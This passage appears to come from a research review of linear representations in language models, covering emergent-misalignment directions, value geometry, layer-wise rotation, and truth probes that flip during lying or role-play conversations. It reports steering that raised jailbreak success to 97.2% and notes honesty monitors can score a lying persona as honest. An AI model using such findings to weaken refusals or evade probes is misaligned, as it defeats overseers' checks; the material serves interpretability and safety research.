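The directions for bad medical advice and odd tastes in music had a cosine similarity of 0.80, although the two have little in common except the format of a conversation. Rewriting the tastes as code reduced the similarity to −0.12. Training on advice also caused more misalignment than training on code with the same content, and changing the format lowered misalignment rates by 52.5% on average.

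Li and colleagues then ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Without ablation, 4.48% of its replies were misaligned and coherent. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

This is good evidence that ablating a direction found with one dataset may not reduce misalignment caused by another, and may even increase it. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents something different in the two models, because ablation sets a value to zero rather than to its normal level. Suppose aligned replies in the medical model had an average value of −4 along the insecure-code direction and misaligned ones had −1. Ablation would move both to 0, past the misaligned average, and could increase misalignment even if the direction represented malice in both models. Setting the value to the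 average for aligned replies would avoid this. The experiment also didn't test a random direction for comparison.

### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. They tested this with 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, each of which a model could answer in an evil way. For each prompt, they recorded the original model's activation at the last token. They then measured its distance from the average activation over the training prompts, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored the replies for evil from 0 to 100.

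Prompts closer to the training data produced more evil replies. The Spearman correlation between distance and evil score, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07. The −0.73 is for groups of up to 20 prompts at the layer with the best correlation, so distance would predict the score for a single prompt less well. In the advice datasets, but not in insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may have made evil replies more likely.

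Other studies also find that similarity matters. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment carried over more easily between subjects than between tasks, so a model trained to be a bad tutor in one subject was often a bad tutor in others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

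Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a generally evil persona, partly because models that were only told to be evil did not show the same pattern. With that instruction, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.08 across four models, but it ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. Olmo's correlation was almost the same after fine-tuning on insecure code (−0.65), so the comparison does not distinguish instructed evil from emergent misalignment in every model.

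An effect of distance is also compatible with a shared direction. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation h to

h + (a·h)v

where v is a direction for malice and a depends on the training data. The dot product a·h determines how far each prompt's activation moves along v. If a = (1, 0), a prompt with the activation (3, 1) moves by 3 units and one with (0.5, 3) by only half a unit. Medical advice and insecure code could then have different vectors a, and so affect different prompts, but the same v. The smallest fine-tunes that cause emergent misalignment have nearly this form. Distance can predict where misalignment will appear without identifying the direction that carries it.

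### Do misaligned models share attention heads?

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components rather than shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on medical, financial and sports advice. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction at a later layer. Of the 368 heads they tested, three ranked in the top five by this measure for all three models. Random rankings would produce fewer than 0.001 such heads on average.

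Replacing each model's top five heads with the original model's versions reduced misalignment:

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads therefore contribute to misalignment, although the test used only nine prompts and more than half of the medical model's misalignment remained. Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, the copied outputs recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned replies over aligned ones. This suggests that the heads function similarly in each model, but the test used fixed replies rather than replies the models wrote.

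The overlap in heads is less surprising than the chance figure implies. All three models were fine-tuned from the same original, in which some heads were already more likely to matter than others. The three misalignment directions were also computed from the same 50 pairs of replies, all written by the medical model, so they would have had much in common even if the fine-tunes did not. Sharing a head also does not imply sharing a direction, since Pandey found heads that served several behaviours but wrote along different directions. Most importantly, Haseeb and Tahir did not test a model trained on insecure code, so their results add to the evidence that models trained on different advice datasets converge, but do not answer Li and colleagues' challenge.

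### Is misalignment one kind of behaviour?

Fine-tuned models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways, which would be unexpected if a single direction carried all misalignment and fine-tuning changed only how far activations moved along it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They scored each change from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible rate). Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the standard eight questions, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with the roughly 0.07 that measurement error would produce.

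These differences are evidence against the simplest version of the single-direction account, but a shared direction could still contribute to several behaviours. In Wang and colleagues' study, models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Directions from the two kinds of model may differ because the models' misaligned replies differ, which could be another reason for the low cosines Li and colleagues found.

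A judge can also label behaviour "misaligned" when it involves no malice. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on good advice that would be bad in other contexts, such as telling researchers to keep their data. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data. Misalignment directions from three such datasets, on privacy, gender equality and physical safety, were nearly orthogonal. Bakman and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a single "evilness" vector in their datasets. But unlike in emergent misalignment, the misbehaviour stayed within the related domain, and nothing in the training data encouraged malice.

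### Format, malice and low cosines

A direction computed as a difference in means can capture format as well as malice. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code tended to answer unrelated questions with code, and the judge did not count those answers as misaligned. If the same happened in Li and colleagues' models, the aligned replies would contain more code than the misaligned ones, and the direction would partly represent the difference between prose and code.

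Suppose the first of two numbers represents malice and the second represents how much a reply resembles code. The medical model writes prose whether or not it is misaligned, so its direction is (1, 0). The insecure-code model's direction is (1, −s), where s is the size of the format difference relative to malice. Their cosine is

1 / √(1 + s²)

With s = 2, the cosine is 0.45, about what Li and colleagues found between medical advice and the same advice written as code. With s at about 5.5, it falls to 0.18, their figure for financial advice and insecure code. A small difference in style could make the cosine negative. If the medical direction were (1, 0.2), its cosine with (1, −5.5) would be slightly below zero, although both directions contain the same amount of malice. Length could have a similar effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that response length and other artefacts of the data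 may account for part of the observed misalignment.

A low cosine also does not prove that two mechanisms are separate, since different vectors can have the same effect on later layers. Soligo and colleagues found an example in a very small fine-tune that worked by adding multiples of one vector. This vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction, but the cosine between the two vectors' effects rose in later layers, reaching 0.42 by layer 40. Li and colleagues' results are harder to explain in this way, because they compared directions at every layer and the cosine between the medical advice and insecure code directions never rose above 0.02. If the directions do converge, differences in format or behaviour must be preventing the cosine from showing it.

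The evidence for a shared direction is therefore good for advice datasets and one starting model. For code datasets, the toxic persona latent and Nadaf's subspace suggest that something is shared, but it may be only a small part of what a difference in means captures.

### An experiment to separate format from malice

Researchers could fine-tune one model on eight datasets that combine two subjects (medicine and computer security), two formats (advice and code) and two kinds of content (harmful and harmless). They would then run all eight models on the same prose replies, so that differences in the models' own writing could not affect the activations. If training on code shifts activations by f and harmful content adds a shift m, the harmful code model shifts by f + m and the harmless one by f, so subtracting the second from the first leaves m. The same subtraction for the advice models also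 removes the effect of format and gives another estimate of m. Repeating each fine-tune with several random seeds would show how high a cosine to expect between two runs on the same data.

The researchers would then test each direction in the other harmful models by setting the activation's value along it to the average in the matching harmless model, rather than ablating the direction. They would compare the effect with that of the model's own direction and with those of random directions along which activations vary about as much. The test prompts should be equally far from both training sets, so that neither set has the advantage of being closer.

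If malice has one direction, the direction from code should reduce misalignment in the advice models about as much as their own direction does, and vice versa. If the mechanisms are separate, each direction should reduce misalignment only in models trained on similar data. It could also be that the part common to both directions reduces misalignment in all the models, while the rest of each direction affects only particular behaviours or formats.

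## How are care and other human values arranged relative to one another?

Care is the opposite of malice, and it resembles other good qualities, such as loyalty, tolerance and tact. If the directions for these qualities overlap in a model, steering it towards care will also change how much it shows the others. Psychologists have a well-tested theory of how human values relate to one another, and researchers have begun to compare this theory with the directions in language models.

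### Schwartz's circle of values

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. His theory has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values have similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, achievement lies opposite benevolence because pursuing one's own success often gets in the way of helping others.

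Care belongs mostly to benevolence, which is concern for the people one deals with regularly. Universalism extends this concern to all people and to nature. A chatbot that helped its user cheat a stranger, for example, might be showing benevolence without universalism.

The boundaries between the values are partly a matter of choice. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) compares the circle of values to the continuum of colours and divides it into 19 values instead of ten. If a model represented values in the same way, care would cover a range of directions that blended gradually into those of neighbouring values.

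The evidence for the circle comes from questionnaires in dozens of countries. Researchers place two values close together if people who identify with one also tend to identify with the other. The circle therefore describes how ratings vary across people.

### Value vectors with and without a prompt

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) extracted two vectors for each of the ten values. They collected 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations and had a model answer them both without a system prompt and with one instructing it to prioritise a value. A second model sorted the replies into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. The difference in means between the two groups gave an intrinsic vector for the unprompted replies and a prompted vector for the prompted ones.

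The two vectors for a value had a positive cosine similarity, and both could steer the model. Han and colleagues tested whether each had an effect of its own by subtracting its projection onto the other. The table shows the increase in the target value's score from steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over the ten values and five languages.

| Steering vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Written answers (0–10) |
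|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | 1.62 | 0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept most of its effect, while the intrinsic vector lost most of its effect. In written answers, however, both kept about half, so the prompted vector's advantage may be specific to questionnaires.

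The part unique to the prompted vectors seems to concern obedience rather than values. When Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from the matching prompted one, the ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476 with one another. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along their average raised the success rate of prompts designed to elicit harmful replies from 13.3% to 97.2% on one benchmark. The extraction method could explain this. When a system prompt asks for benevolence, replies that express it also follow the prompt and replies that don't express it disobey, so the difference in means mixes the value with compliance. The part unique to the intrinsic vectors made the wording of replies more varied.

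Han and colleagues computed a shared axis for each value to isolate what its intrinsic and prompted vectors have in common. If the two vectors are equally long, this axis lies halfway between them. The first two principal components of the ten shared axes explained 72.5% of their variance, compared with about 22% if the axes had been spread evenly over the nine dimensions that ten points can occupy. The values also formed groups that fit Schwartz's theory. After rotation and scaling, their match to the theory's four broad groups had an R² of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect and random positions would average about 0.33. The match for the ten separate values was also better than chance. The axes that separate intrinsic from prompted vectors did not form a circle.

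### Do steering vectors form the same circle?

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested a finer version of the theory, which has 20 values and separates caring from dependability within benevolence. They built about 26,000 examples, mostly from human-written arguments annotated with the values each argument appeals to. Each example pairs an answer that expresses a value with a neutral answer to the same question.

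Twenty values around a circle are 18° apart, so the theory predicts a similarity of cos(18° × k) for two values that are k steps apart. This is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues extracted a steering vector for each value, subtracted the average of all 20, and compared the cosines between the resulting vectors with the predictions for all 190 pairs. The table gives the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B before and after assistant training. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model without assistant training chose answers expressing the target value when steered.

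| Source of the vector | Before | After | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Gradient descent on the answers | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |

Vectors trained by gradient descent to produce the right answers steered this model almost as well as the others but did not reliably show the circle. This fits the earlier finding that many different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour. However, the trained vectors are not always as effective. In Llama 3.1 8B, they improved accuracy by only 6.0 points, compared with 17.6 for the difference in means.

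The best correlation, 0.51, means the theory accounts for about a quarter of the variation in similarity. Larger models in the same family usually matched the theory better, but the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 0.38, less than the 0.41 scored by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reported probability of getting 0.51 by chance is below 10⁻¹³, but this calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent when they come from only 20 vectors.

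Some of the agreement may also come from the annotations. If many arguments are labeled as both caring and concern for all people, the two vectors come from similar texts and will point in similar directions. When Abootorabi and colleagues prioritized arguments with a single label, the correlation for the difference in means fell from 0.46 to 0.32, though about half of the arguments still had several labels. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, so the change of examples may explain part of the drop.

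Subtracting the average vector can also make similar vectors point in opposite directions. Suppose the vectors for care and power are (5, 1) and (5, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.92, so steering towards care also moves activations towards power. Subtracting their average, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites. Two values can therefore be opposite each other on the circle even if steering towards one increases both.

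The same caution applies to the study's behavioural test, which measured how steering towards each value affected the other 19. For vectors that matched the circle, neighbouring values gained more than opposing ones. But the analysis first subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change, so it shows that opposing values gained less than expected, not that they declined.

### Do models confuse different kinds of good?

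Care may also overlap with nonmoral qualities. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate sentences for moral, grammatical and economic value. They took 17 actions, from very good to very bad, and wrote four versions of each with progressively more grammatical errors. In another set, each scene contained an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch.

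Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, this model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. Its economic ratings correlated more strongly with the morality of the scene (0.73) than with the object's price (about 0.3). The confusion between morality and grammar appeared mainly in open models and not in the large closed ones, but some small closed models confused moral with economic value. The confusion was also present in the activations of models without assistant training, so assistant training is not its only cause.

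Morality distorted the other ratings, but grammar and price hardly affected moral ratings. Overlapping directions can produce this asymmetry even though cosine similarity is symmetric. Suppose the moral and grammatical directions have a cosine of 0.3. Changing a cruel act to a kind one might move the activation 10 units along the moral direction and therefore 3 units along the grammatical one. Correcting a grammatical error might move it 2 units along the grammatical direction and therefore 0.6 units along the moral one. The moral change would then affect the grammar rating more than the correction would.

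Cho and colleagues tested whether the overlap affects behaviour by reversing the activation's value along the morality vector, because ordinary ablation had not worked reliably. In Qwen2.5 7B, this reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to as low as 0.68. But the grammar ratings improved, and the correlation between economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Moral information had evidently been interfering with the other judgements. If the interference were purely linear, a complete reversal would make good acts look cheap instead of expensive, so the improvement suggests the intervention cancelled only part of the moral information.

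### Many scales, few dimensions

This confusion may arise because many judgements share a general dimension of good and bad. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people's ratings of words on dozens of scales mostly reduce to three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same pattern in the vectors that models assign to words before the first layer. They used pairs of opposites to compute directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. Three components explained 40% to 55% of the variation in where 301 words fell on these scales. They would have explained 11% if the scales had been unrelated. In the Gemma models, the first component was again good–bad, while the second was closer to vividness than to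 strength. The trait vectors behind the Assistant Axis also varied mostly along a few dimensions.

The overlaps affected the models' answers. Moving the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" could make a model more likely to associate winter with kindness than with cruelty. Across pairs of scales, these side effects grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, the effects averaged about 10 percentage points.

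### Steering care without its neighbours

Suppose care has the direction (1, 0) and conformity, which includes a reluctance to upset people, has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6. Steering by 5 units along care also raises the activation's value along conformity by 5 × 0.6 = 3. To avoid this, a researcher can subtract the part of the care direction that lies along conformity:

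(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

Dividing by its length, 0.8, gives the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to conformity. The table compares three ways of steering.

| Steering vector | Length | Change along care | Change along conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| (5, −3.75) | 6.25 | 5 | 0 |

Removing the overlap weakens steering unless the vector is made longer. If the cosine similarity is s, the vector has to be 1/√(1 − s²) times as long to have the same effect on care. The factor is 1.25 here, but it would be about 2 for the coordination and power directions in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), which have a correlation of 0.87. Longer vectors are more likely to push activations to values they never normally take.

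The other drawback is a loss of meaning. If consideration for people's feelings is part of both care and conformity, removing the overlap takes it out of care. Kozlowski and colleagues found evidence of such a loss: when they transformed the word vectors so that the main directions of variation no longer overlapped, the correlation between the models' scales and human ratings fell by about 20%.

Overlap between directions does not always predict side effects. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along one of two cultural dimensions also shifted the other, 72% to 81% as much. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, got a different result with four values in answers about climate change, including social justice and concern for future generations. Their steering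 directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another in Llama 3.1 8B. In a smaller Llama model, where the directions also overlapped heavily, the researchers scored steered answers against unsteered ones, with 50% meaning no change.

| Steering | Steered answer emphasises the target value more | Steered answer emphasises the other values more |
|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 55.2% | 49.4% |
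| With the overlap removed | 56.8% | 42.9% |

Before the correction, steering had not increased the other values. The correction hardly strengthened the target value, but it pushed the others below their normal level. Using it to make a model more caring could therefore reduce the model's tolerance or fairness along with the unwanted conformity.

### A map of concepts or a set of priorities?

Schwartz finds that people differ greatly in which values they put first, although the pattern of conflict and compatibility among values is much the same everywhere. Even if we know that care lies opposite power, we can't tell which of the two someone would choose. Likewise, we would learn little about what a model values even if its values formed a perfect circle.

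In a model, the circle could also come from the way people write about values. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, used models that represent a text's meaning as a vector. They gave these models the 57 statements in Schwartz's questionnaire, without asking for answers, and subtracted the average vector from each statement's vector. The similarities between the resulting vectors explained 55% of the variance in the similarities between values in human data, so the wording of the statements was enough to recover much of the circle.

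Part of the pattern also appears in ordinary writing. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* describes a test of a dictionary of value words on blogs, fiction, Facebook posts and essays. The broad groups matched the theory, but the two values closest to care were among the least reliably placed. Universalism tended to merge with values such as tradition and security, and benevolence often lay close to hedonism.

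A language model trained on such text could learn the circle as knowledge of concepts, without any disposition to act on it. The effect of assistant training also suggests that the knowledge and the disposition are separate. This training is meant to make models more helpful and considerate, yet it roughly halved the correlation between the difference-in-means vectors and Schwartz's circle.

Steering along value directions can change which value a model puts first. Han and colleagues found that steering towards benevolence reduced power-seeking and ethical violations on a benchmark, while steering towards power increased both. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) studied directions for trade-offs between pairs of values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A direction built from other pairs shifted a judge's rating of the model's priorities by 42.8 points on average, compared with 59.0 for a direction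 fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random directions. To find out which value a model puts first without steering, researchers would have to observe its choices when values conflict, for example when caring for a user conflicts with obeying an instruction.

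## Does a trait's direction stay the same across layers and during a conversation?

Researchers usually extract a trait's direction at one layer, from short prompts, and then use it on longer and more varied text. This works only if the direction still represents the trait in that text. The direction could change across layers, because each layer changes the activation, and during a conversation, because each new message changes what the model is computing.

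### How a layer changes a direction

Each layer adds its contribution to the residual stream, so a difference in means changes from layer to layer in a simple way. Let d be the average activation for caring replies minus the average for cold ones, and let g be the same difference between the layer's contributions. After the layer, the difference is

d′ = d + g

The direction stays the same only if g is very short or points along d. Suppose d = (3, 0). If g = (0, 4), the new difference, d + g, is (3, 4), and its cosine similarity with d is 0.6. The layer has added information about care without removing any, and the two kinds of reply are still 3 units apart along the old direction. If g = (−3, 4), the new difference is (0, 4). The layer has moved the information, so a probe that reads the first number no longer detects a difference between the replies. A low cosine similarity between layers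 can occur in either case.

### How similar are directions at different layers?

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built vectors for risk-taking in nine ways in four models with 28 to 34 layers, and compared each vector with its counterparts at other layers. The absolute cosine similarity was about 0.5 for vectors two layers apart and close to chance for vectors eight layers apart. Steady rotation would produce roughly this pattern, since halving the cosine every two layers leaves 0.06 after eight.

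One vector, from the persona-vector procedure, was much more stable, with a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even between layers 14 to 16 apart. This may be because that procedure averages over all the tokens of the model's replies, while most of the other methods read only the last token of the prompt.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) found similar rotation for 17 concepts in 29 models that had only been pretrained. For each concept, Henry compared the directions at the start and end of a range of layers around a peak in the separation between positive and negative examples. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.285, while estimation error alone would have given about 0.97. If the layers had removed nothing and only added a perpendicular component, that component would have to be about 3.4 times as long as the original difference. Henry ignored the cosine's sign, so a direction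 that reversed completely would count as unchanged.

The change can also be sudden. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, followed persona vectors for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour. The vectors turned gradually in early layers, then sharply at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, and stayed nearly constant after that. In each model, the sharp turn came from the layer's attention output, and the same three heads contributed most for every trait. When a system prompt told Qwen to show a trait, disabling the main heads in layer 20 and two nearby layers greatly reduced the trait, while disabling random heads did not. In Gemma-3-12B, however, the vectors turned sharply several times.

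Some directions stay similar across more layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares vectors from three prompt cues in Gemma-3 12B, taken at layers from 12 to 41. The cosines between them were 0.49 to 0.82, even though the vectors differed in both cue and layer. How quickly a direction changes therefore seems to depend on the feature, the model and the extraction method.

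Rotation also affects comparisons between traits. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the relationships between trait vectors from the same layer stayed much the same at different depths, even though each vector rotated. Averaging each trait's vector across layers before comparing traits changed the similarities roughly eightfold, because it mixed nearly orthogonal versions of the same vector. Researchers should therefore compute the cosine similarity between two traits using vectors from the same layer.

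### How researchers choose a layer

Chen and colleagues chose layers for their persona vectors by testing steering at every fourth layer. Layer 20 worked best for most traits in Qwen2.5-7B, and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B. Later studies often reuse these results. Izawa and colleagues steered at the same layers, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues relied on the finding to choose layers 16 and 20 in two other models.

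*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares the similarities among Qwen2.5-7B's directions for 385 personality traits with the similarities people perceive among those traits. The match was closest at layer 20, with a correlation of 0.76. Izawa and colleagues found the sharp turn at the same layer. In Llama the turn came at layer 14, which checking only every fourth layer would have missed.

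Researchers who study truth often choose the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the scatter within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this layer differs from task to task, and that the choice can change how truth appears to be represented. In Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along the two directions that Bürger and colleagues had identified, a general truth direction and one that reverses for negated sentences. At layer 7, the general direction accounted for about 10% and the reversing direction for about 38%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. The two-dimensional representation may therefore be a stage in the computation. Researchers who looked only at layer 7 could have concluded that truth has no general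 direction, and those who looked only at later layers might not have noticed the second dimension.

Another option is to take the direction from a layer just after it stops rotating. In Henry's study, directions chosen this way did better than directions from the peak layer in 69% of comparisons. But they beat directions from other layers at a similar depth in only 53%, which is no better than chance, so the advantage came from using a later layer rather than from finding the exact point where the rotation stopped.

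### Why do the middle layers work best?

The theorems that predict linear representations apply only to the last layer, but researchers find the clearest ones in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. In the studies they review, probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity worked best in the middle layers and then declined, and political perspective showed a similar peak. Probes for places and dates stopped gaining accuracy about halfway through the network. One earlier proposal, based on information theory, addresses why middle layers often provide better representations than the last one, but not why those representations are linear.

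For steering, part of the answer may lie in how the last layer works. Leaving aside the final rescaling, adding αv there changes the score for each possible next token y by

α v·γ(y)

This amount is the same whatever the text says, because the token's vector γ(y) is fixed. Steering towards care at the last layer can therefore only favour the same words everywhere, such as "sorry", even in a recipe. When steering is applied at a middle layer, the later layers can turn it into words that suit the context. At a very early layer, the problem is that the model may not yet have computed what the trait depends on.

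This argument does not explain why probes also work best in the middle layers. The last layers might discard information about a trait after using it to choose a word, although the persona vectors Izawa and colleagues studied stayed stable to the end.

### What happens when a prompt asks for a lie?

The direction for truth can also depend on the instructions. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements under a prompt that asked for honest answers and under 156 prompts that asked for false ones. At each layer, they computed a truth direction for each condition as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. The two directions were nearly parallel until about layer 9, then became orthogonal, and were almost opposite by the later layers.

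The same reversal appeared when the model agreed with a user's wrong opinion, and when it had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's viewpoint. It also appeared when a role, such as a salesperson on commission, gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to do so. Copying the outputs of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones changed both the answers and the directions, while copying the outputs of random heads changed almost nothing. Yang and colleagues conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie.

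A direction can appear to rotate even if nothing in the network rotates, as may have happened with the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement. Suppose a layer represents whether a statement is true along t and which answer the model will give along an orthogonal direction, o. The difference between true and false statements is then a multiple of t + o when the model is honest and of t − o when it lies. The cosine between these differences falls from 1 towards −1 as the model settles on an answer and o grows longer than t. At a cosine of −0.9, t would still be almost a quarter as long as o, so a late layer could still represent whether the statement is true, although a probe trained only on honest answers would mostly detect the model's answer.

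### The same direction over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction keeps its meaning as messages accumulate. They wrote yes/no questions, half with "Yes" as the correct answer and half with "No". Some were about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the topic of a particular conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question with each answer and recorded the activation at the answer token. A linear probe trained on the general questions then gave every answer a score φ for how factual it looked.

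They summarised the scores as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The sum is over the questions q, where a⁺ is the factual answer to each question and a⁻ is the non-factual one. If "No" scored 3 and "Yes" scored −2 on the question about sound, that question would add 5 to the margin. If the scores later became −1 and 2, it would subtract 3. The margin is positive when the probe scores the factual answers higher overall, and negative when it scores them lower. A long conversation cannot make the margin negative just by shifting every activation equally, because the shift cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

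The first test was a short exchange in which the user declared "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The margin fell sharply after this message and was negative after two example questions with reversed answers. A direction for ethics, extracted from questions about right and wrong, also flipped. Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect the expected answer, which is normally also the true one. They trained a more robust probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, and labelled the answers by the real facts in both cases. They then tested it on two longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

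In both conversations, the robust probe's margin stayed positive for general facts but became negative for questions about the topic. The model's answers changed in much the same way, as the percentages of correct answers in this table show.

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
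| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The chakras result is the clearer of the two, because people disagree about which answers about machine consciousness are factual. Using a different layer would not have avoided the problem, because the flip appeared as soon as a probe could reliably identify facts, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted in later layers. The flip was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

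### Replays, arguments and stories

Lampinen and colleagues had replayed both conversations as though Gemma had written them. When they instead held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, the margin flipped in much the same way. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin moved back and forth as the speaker changed.

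Stories shifted the margin for related questions far less than the conversations did. The margin barely changed after the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious. The topic alone is therefore not enough to flip the direction.

The change was also partly reversible. The researchers extended the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for questions about chakras rose substantially, though not above zero. The margin for general facts fell, even though the model still answered about 95% of those questions correctly.

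### Steering that changes its effect

Lampinen and colleagues also fitted a direction at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". They then steered the model with this direction. On questions about chakras, steering made "Yes" more likely with an empty prompt but "No" more likely after the chakras conversation. On questions about consciousness, steering had a similar effect before and after the conversation.

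The reversal is possible because a vector's effect also depends on the later layers. Adding a small αv to the activation changes the preference for "Yes" by about α(w·v), where w describes how that preference responds to changes in the activation. Because w depends on the context, the effect can change sign even when v stays fixed. For example, if v = (1, 0) and w changes from (2, 1) to (−1, 1), the effect goes from about 2α to about −α.

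This experiment does not show that the factuality direction causes the model's answers, because that direction comes from a different token. The study also covers only a few conversations and tests answers to questions rather than a disposition such as honesty.

### Role, expected answer or changed meaning?

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model takes on a role and the direction represents what is true for that role. This fits the results from the argument, where the margin changed with the speaker, and from the stories, which did not require the model to speak as a character. On this account, an honesty vector extracted from a short prompt might still represent honesty, but the honesty of whichever character the model is playing. A model playing a god could claim divine powers and still score as honest, because the claim is true for the character. A monitor would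 then need another way to check whether the claim is true in the real world.

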